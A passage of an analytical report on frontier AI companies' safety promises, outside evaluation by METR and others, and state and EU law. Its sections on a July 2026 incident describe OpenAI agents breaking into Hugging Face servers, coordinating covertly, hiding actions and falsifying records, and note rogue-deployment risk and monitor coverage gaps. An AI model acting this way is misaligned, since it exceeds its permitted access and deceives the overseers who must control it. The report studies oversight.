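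Anthropic has met some of the goals. By 2 April 2026, it had launched the security projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones, which was necessary because launching a project is much easier than finishing it. Anthropic also wanted an internal method for finding ways around its weapons classifiers that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties held between April and September.

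That goal is a good model for the others because it had a date, a measurable standard and a comparison with people outside the company, although Anthropic did the grading. A later goal is easier to meet without doing the work well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to produce policy proposals on the speed of AI research by that date. Outsiders can easily see whether a document appears, but they will find it harder to judge whether it is any good.

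If Anthropic misses any of these goals, it can still train and release its next model. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to supply enough pressure, and he thinks they did more than the threat of a halt to make the old policy effective. Mowshowitz doubts that the threat of looking bad will give the company the same incentive. They may both be right about different goals. Embarrassment is probably enough to get a research project finished, since skipping it would save only some staff time. It is much less likely to make the company delay a major release, which is what the old promise was meant to do.

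Anthropic can also change the goals. It says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. It keeps the old ones in a public archive, so anyone can check.

### Changing a requirement shortly before it applies

A company can escape a requirement by changing only part of its policy. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic narrowed the protection that the ASL-3 security standard required against the company's own staff. Eight days later, it activated the standard for the first time.

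Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The danger at this level came from many people using a model without restrictions, and Anthropic thought a widely shared trick for getting around the safeguards was a more likely cause than theft. Few employees could have stolen the model, so protecting against them would hardly have changed the risk. For the threshold on AI research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

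These are sensible arguments, but Anthropic could have made them long before May 2025, because they depend on the nature of the threat, not on anything it learned that month. Karnofsky later wrote that people had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. This disagreement explains why the footnote needed changing, and it suggests that Anthropic could not have met the old requirement on time under that strict reading.

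Something similar happened in February 2026. On the 10th, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's safety policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. But the rewrite had been under way for a year, and on the day of the announcement Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the written case would have.

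Anthropic then revised the new research threshold twice. In April it specified that progress in AI itself had to double, because the earlier wording could have referred to researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI's contribution only offset a slowdown elsewhere. Both changes made the threshold harder to reach, at least compared with one reading of the earlier text. But in November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, which is good evidence that it was trying to define a difficult idea rather than simply making the threshold too hard to meet.

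Outsiders can rarely be sure of a company's motives, but they can check whether a change depends on new information and whether it helps the company just when it needs help. Motives would matter less if there were a waiting period before rules could be loosened. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish changes on or before the day they take effect, so it can loosen a rule without advance notice. If stricter rules had applied at once and looser ones only after six months, the May 2025 change would have come too late for the release of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic would have had to meet the original standard, find an equivalent or delay the release. However, a company would sometimes have to follow a bad rule for six months.

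### Promises that depend on competitors

A company can lower its standards without breaking its promise if the promise includes a clause permitting weaker safeguards when a competitor goes ahead without adequate ones. The second version of Anthropic's policy had such a clause, but to use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the American government to act.

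OpenAI's stricter clause applies only once another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed. Tying the clause to a release helps because anyone can see a release. Anthropic's old clause could apply when a competitor was merely "about to pass" a threshold, which would have been almost impossible for outsiders to check.

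OpenAI's condition that loosening its safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk could still allow a large increase if several companies followed the same rule. Suppose that six companies each loosen their safeguards and each increases the total risk by 3 percent. Each could argue that its own contribution is not meaningful, but together they would raise the risk by about 19 percent (1.03^6 = 1.194). A better rule would require each company to consider what would happen if every company in the same position did the same.

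Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under version 3 of its policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them in certain situations. The table lists the promises in version 3.4 about delaying "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

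| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay |

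The last row is inferred from the other two and probably describes the most common situation, because Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know which case applies. Under the old policy, a company that was unsure about its competitors had to keep its safeguards. Now it has to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence, so it can go ahead when it is unsure.

The second row resembles the example of companies A and B, except that every relevant competitor has to show that it is being careful. If even one refuses, Anthropic is released from the promise. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, the condition will rarely be met unless governments impose it.

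The new rule is stricter in one respect. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report in which it makes this argument. The Trust had no veto under version 2.2.

### Slowing down without a promise

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and other safeguards (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei described such steps as voluntary and as demonstrating the principles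 he wants in law.

The delay supports Karnofsky's view that a company can do the right thing without having committed to it. It may also have cost the company less money than the argument about competition implied. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. The rise is some reason to doubt that every pause is ruinous, though investors may have been reacting to something else that day. If companies gain less from going ahead than their leaders assume, promises to wait are easier to keep than version 3 implies.

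In the spring, Mowshowitz had written that he would publicly admit his mistake if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. A six-week delay with a rising share price is a weak test of whether it would. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time, but until then Anthropic can end the delay at any time without breaking its policy.

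## What outside evaluators can verify

A company may keep a promise for years even if it is free to drop it, and the promise is more useful if outsiders can see whether the company is keeping it. How much they can see depends on how the company worded the promise and whom it lets in to check.

Five questions help to judge any promise to build oversight first:

1. Does the promise name the gate?
2. Can people observe whether the company has met the condition?
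3. Does the evidence date from before the gate?
4. Can someone the company does not control inspect the evidence?
5. Does the promise state what follows if the company fails?

If a company promises only to have monitoring "in place", without saying which step must wait for it, the company could switch the monitor on the day after a dangerous training run and claim to have kept its word. OpenAI's condition for restarting training in September 2026 was that it be confident in its additional safeguards, and outsiders cannot observe that confidence. xAI published its safety report on Grok 4 only after releasing the model, so the report could not have informed anyone's view of whether to release it. If a promise states no consequence for failed safeguards, a company can discover that its safeguards don't work, report this honestly and carry on.

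The table applies the questions to Anthropic's former promise to pause, as it stood in version 2.2 of the company's policy, to OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical level, and to OpenAI's October 2026 statement that it monitors every RL run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

| Question | Anthropic's former promise to pause | OpenAI's rule for Critical models | OpenAI's statement on monitoring RL |
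|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Yes: deploying or storing the model, and training others as capable | Partly: further development, but two passages differ on when it may resume | No: OpenAI describes its practice without making it a condition for starting a run |
| Observable condition | Partly: Anthropic defined the threshold in words, and test results were ambiguous | Partly: OpenAI defined the threshold in words and left the safeguards undefined | Yes, for anyone who can see the computing records |
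| Evidence before the gate | Yes for deployment, less reliably for training | Not always: early tests are optional | Possible, but OpenAI does not promise it |
| Outside inspection | Weak: the Long-Term Benefit Trust learned of decisions but had no veto | Not required | Partial: METR and Redwood Research tested the system but have not verified the fixes |
| Consequence of failure | Yes: substitute measures, withdrawal, deletion or a pause | Yes: a halt | None stated |

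Anthropic's promise does best on these questions, but the company abandoned it. The questions test whether outsiders could catch a breach, not whether the company will keep its promise.

OpenAI's statement about RL is hardly a promise, but it is the easiest of the three to check because it concerns a matter of fact, whether the monitor received what the models wrote. METR and Redwood Research could quantify OpenAI's coverage in July, but no evaluator could do the same for a claim that risks are "sufficiently minimized".

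OpenAI could turn the statement into a promise that satisfies all five questions. For example, it could promise not to begin any RL run of a model at Astra's level until an outside assessor has confirmed, from the computing records of a short trial run, that the monitor receives at least 99 percent of the model's output. If the share later fell below 99 percent for an hour, OpenAI would stop the run, and it would publish the reason within ten days. Including specific numbers matters more than which numbers OpenAI chooses.

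Most claims about risk can't be rewritten so easily. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators of the July break-in but was writing for herself, argues that companies do not make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to do well on them. If she is right, evaluators can already verify many facts about safeguards but can offer only a second opinion on the overall level of risk.

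### What companies publish about themselves

The oldest source of evidence is the system card, which a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, the outside teams looked at the model's ability to act alone for long periods, deceive people, undermine oversight, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

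Such tests have the advantage of producing evidence before the release gate, but the company writes the card. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". A reader who sees no finding on some danger can't tell whether the testers found nothing, never looked, or found something that OpenAI left out. Testers sometimes reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing their own summaries, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

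A system card also appears only when a company releases a model, and the July break-in mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic's risk reports suit such cases better. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, with some redactions, and explains how its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another. In certain circumstances, the policy requires an outside review. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, but it promises to choose people without major conflicts of interest and to show them all or nearly all of the unredacted text.

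Anthropic's models did not yet require a review when the policy took effect in February 2026, but METR was already doing pilot reviews. For the first pilot, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). For the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

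The next round showed why access to the private text matters. Anthropic's public risk report for August described AI as speeding up the company's research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

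The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is roughly a doubling. Anthropic's public sentence fairly stated its best guess but left out the uncertainty, which readers needed to know to judge whether the threshold was near. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

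METR published that review on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. The timing doesn't prove that the review influenced the announcement, since Anthropic also had its share offering to consider. But the review gave the public a more accurate picture than the company's own report had, which is about as much as one can ask of a reviewer with no power to stop anything.

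### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start rogue deployments outside the companies' control. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

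METR asked whether agents had the means to do harm, might have a motive to try, and had an opportunity despite the safeguards. It concluded that the agents of February and March could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to detect and shut down. It expected the risk to get substantially worse in the following months.

In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says the depth of its access let it make a firmer statement about risk than its earlier projects could support. METR also argues that, for risks from misaligned models, examining a whole company at intervals is more promising than examining a single model at its release.

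The companies could not veto the public report. This was progress, because under some earlier arrangements METR had needed their approval for certain evaluation reports. But any company could withdraw from the exercise without METR disclosing it, until the company approved its private information for publication, so outsiders cannot tell whether any did. If five companies had begun and the one with the worst monitoring had withdrawn, readers would have seen results only for the other four, and the industry would have looked safer than it was.

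The companies could also remove or anonymise private details about themselves, and METR noted this only when it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to the assessment, partly to keep good relations with the companies. It also tried not to invite comparisons between them. The report is therefore valuable evidence about the industry in early 2026 but almost useless for checking whether any one company has kept a particular promise.

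### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study what its agents had done. METR had agreed to a two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, for a total of six days on site.

The extra visits made a large difference. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. To test the new set, METR picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Evaluators should do this kind of check whenever a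 company chooses the data, because otherwise they are verifying only the company's sample.

The team was also limited to requesting data and could not look through OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers, so METR couldn't test how the model would have acted under different instructions. The transcripts were too long to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that its analysis tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that the model had sometimes misled the team.

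The most important limit was the scope. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the agents had got into its systems, how well the company had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would work.

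Fortune reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the official starting date as 26 June, but almost everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The official period included 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff learned what the agents were doing and let the test continue, but none of the seven questions covered that decision. OpenAI also claims that its newer monitoring would have given warning of the breach. This may be correct, but the investigation provides no evidence for it, because the investigators, who were best placed to check the claim, were not asked to do so.

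OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It limited METR to thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR states that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also concedes that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

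Despite these many limits, the investigation seems to have been genuine. It produced much of what outsiders know about the agents' motives, and OpenAI gave the team more data on request. But it covered the models and almost none of OpenAI's own conduct.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff, so it does not have to guess which documents to ask for. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a team from METR had started. The company is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

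Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic cannot block METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

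The first large result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out three weeks later under looser terms, which let Anthropic redact any information that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The work had begun in August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, which may explain the looser terms. METR's next few reports from inside the company should show whether the new terms lead to fewer redactions.

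Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. That comes to nearly 140 working days, compared with at most 18 for the three people who went to OpenAI in the summer. The METR staff who went to Anthropic concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

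Readers can follow only part of METR's reasoning. On Anthropic's internal index of ability, METR calculated a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The redacted evidence was supposed to help narrow this range, but METR found much of it ambiguous too. METR's conclusion is useful to readers who trust METR, but others have little to go on except its table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

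OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. For a promise tied to a gate, a delay can be worse than a redaction, because a full report that appears a month after the model has passed the gate can no longer affect the decision.

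The table compares the terms on which evaluators have worked.

| Channel | Access | Who sets the terms | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Versions of one model, usually shortly before release | The company | What the company includes, and sometimes the tester's own summary |
| Review of an Anthropic risk report | The private text, with answers to questions | Anthropic, which appoints the reviewer | The reviewer's report, after redactions |
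| Frontier Risk Report | The strongest internal models of four companies, and private data | METR, though companies could leave silently | METR's report, without details that the companies held back |
| July investigation | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR's report on seven questions, after redactions |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic | METR's reports, with redactions in set categories |
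| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever each agreed scope allows | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | The assessors' reports, after redactions and possible delays |

None of these evaluators has a right to access the companies they examine. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can remove its examiners. Gyges considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it examines. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

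The charge that METR is too close to AI companies is serious, but its record suggests that it can still act as a check on them. In October and November 2026 it reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, disputed Anthropic's account of a threshold and told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Money is also less of a problem than one might expect. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, only access and free use of models, and METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

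METR needs access, and Gyges has the stronger argument on this point. The only protection against losing access is publicity. A company that expelled a team it had publicly announced would have to explain why, whereas a company could have left METR's earlier pilot without anyone noticing.

It is less clear who will pay for evaluation as it grows. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, but that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report. A firm that invests on that scale could lose a lot of money if it falls out with the company it evaluates. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging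 Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### What staff can tell an evaluator

However good their access, evaluators depend on a company's employees to explain what it shows them. During its July investigation, METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to find out how the company had compiled the data. If a system is missing from the list of systems, only staff are likely to mention it.

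On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

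The two accounts may be compatible, since an employee could break the rules in passing sensitive information to an evaluator and still be acting out of concern for safety. To decide between them, one would have to see the messages and the policies, and know whether OpenAI had punished similar lapses unrelated to safety.

The dismissals affect other staff regardless of who was right. The three dismissed employees wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs and isn't sure which details an evaluator may hear has good reason to say as little as possible. Whistleblower law offers some protection to people who report dangers, but evaluators mostly need employees to speak frankly in ordinary conversation.

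A company can remove much of the uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues partly does this. It would be more convincing if METR could also report publicly when staff seemed afraid to talk.

### How quickly a good result goes out of date

An outside evaluation of an AI system can quickly go out of date. AI companies replace their strongest models every few months, and between models they change the tools that agents can use, the networks they run on and the monitors that watch them.

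Suppose there is a 15 percent chance each month that some change opens a new gap in monitoring. One month after a perfect inspection, the chance that the system still has no gaps is 85 percent. After six months it is 0.85^6, or about 38 percent. The 15 percent is invented, but in September a configuration error undid part of OpenAI's new isolation within weeks, which suggests that the figure isn't absurdly high.

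Much of the time in which an evaluation result is current passes before it is published. METR stopped collecting evidence for its Frontier Risk Report on 16 March 2026 and published the report in May. By 11 July, when OpenAI's agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, the evidence was 117 days old. If ability doubles every four months, models had become almost twice as capable by then. METR's conclusion may have been correct for March, and METR had warned that it would not hold for long. Its review of Anthropic's August risk report came out 113 days after the date of the models described, and METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

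Bad results stay informative for longer than good ones. If evaluators find a gap, outsiders can reasonably assume that it is still there until someone has checked the repair, so it matters that METR and Redwood Research have not verified OpenAI's fixes. Outsiders have no similar grounds for assuming that a good result still holds. METR published its test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and had not published a second one by early November, so even a very favourable reading of the first provides little evidence about the monitoring of Anthropic's current models.

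Companies could deal with this by having every inspection expire, perhaps after 90 days or when a notably more capable model arrives, whichever comes first. Embedded evaluators make this practical because they don't have to renegotiate access each time and could track a figure such as monitoring coverage daily. When a model reached its next gate, the company would have to treat an expired inspection as if it had never happened.

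## What the law requires and can enforce

Outside evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation. A law could make their inspections compulsory, and could bar a company from training or using a model until its safeguards work. The main laws on frontier AI mostly do neither. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, and New York will require much the same from January 2027. The European Union requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, but lets each company decide whether it has done enough to release a model. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable.

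### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and RL. The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

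The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects the weights of unreleased models, and reviews the risk before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house.

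The legislature left the content of these rules to the companies. A company could probably wait until a month into a training run to start monitoring without breaking the law, as long as it described this plan honestly in its framework and followed it. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) finds that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

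SB 53 does set a deadline for one document, the report on a new frontier model, which a developer must publish by the time it releases the model. A large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments in the report. The law would now forbid late reports like those on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, at least for models above the compute threshold. A company could still argue that an early version did not need a report, because the law does not treat outside access as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

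The compute threshold may leave a larger gap. By Anthropic's count, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. If the statute's method of counting gives the same result, those models are not frontier models under California law, and SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish reports on them. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether lawmakers should update the definition.

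The public learns much less about internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. Officials receive some information about unreleased models, but the law gives them no power to delay a model's internal use while they read the summaries.

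Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It isn't clear that this duty covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records, but the company's lawyers could dispute that this showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawmakers narrowed certain categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly's analysis. This makes the reports less useful as warnings.

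SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, but not conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR. It would therefore probably have been little help to the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, at least to the extent that their dispute was about talking to METR. Lawmakers also dropped contractors from the protection, although contractors do some of the testing that might reveal a problem.

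Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the act. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A large developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about its risks, or failing to follow its own framework. The rule on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

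### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

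The first version of the RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced this ban with duties modelled on California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. "Unreasonable risk" was vague, as Hochul complained, and a developer would have made the first judgement about it. But a court could have reviewed that judgement, and a developer could not have complied just by following a weak policy of its own.

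New York requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the department can make rules, so New York may be able to demand more detail without passing another law. The office and the state's Attorney General will share enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Polk. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts the penalties at $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations, and adds that private citizens cannot sue under the act.

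### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers more models and gives officials much stronger powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so officials can hear about a model while it is still in training. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

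These duties have applied since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice, published that July, sets out one way to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act and show how it does so.

The safety and security chapter comes closer than either American law to requiring oversight before capabilities. A company that signs has to define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, it must act on them and reassess them before proceeding.

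Before a release, the company must prepare a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable, what would change that conclusion, and what its tests and any outside evaluators found. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim one. The company can release the model before the Office has read either report.

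After that, the Office can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times the most that California can collect for one violation of SB 53.

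The Act is weakest on models that a company keeps to itself. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and one of its recitals suggests that purely internal use usually doesn't count as reaching the market. The Code calls for companies to assess risks throughout a model's life. That helps when the model goes on sale in Europe, but the Code would have been a doubtful basis for acting on the unreleased research model behind most of the July break-in.

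| Law | Gate | Evidence | Inspector | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Report due by public release; other gates only if the company's framework sets them | Published framework and report; confidential summaries on internal use | None with a right to inspect; the Attorney General can investigate and sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with rulemaking power | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
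| EU AI Act with the Code | The company must find the risks acceptable before it proceeds; report normally due by release | Unredacted framework and Model Report | AI Office, which can test models or appoint experts | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal |

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, described it in a release on the California State Senate website as codifying the voluntary commitments that AI companies had already made. The law does this mainly by requiring large developers to "comply with" their own frameworks. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now, if a large developer promises in its framework to have a safeguard working before it deploys a model and then deploys without it, the Attorney General can sue without showing that anyone was harmed.

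In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation that a company had broken it. The group alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. OpenAI had also used the model's safety report to clarify wording in the framework that it considered ambiguous. Fortune reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

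If OpenAI's framework was ambiguous, the ambiguity helped the company. The law makes companies follow rules that they write themselves, which gives them a reason to keep those rules vague. Suppose one company promises that its monitors will examine at least 99 percent of a model's output in every RL run, and another promises "appropriate monitoring". Both carry out 40 runs and examine 95 percent of the output in each. The first company has broken its promise 40 times and could owe as much as $40 million if a court treats each run as a violation, while the second has probably not broken its promise at all.

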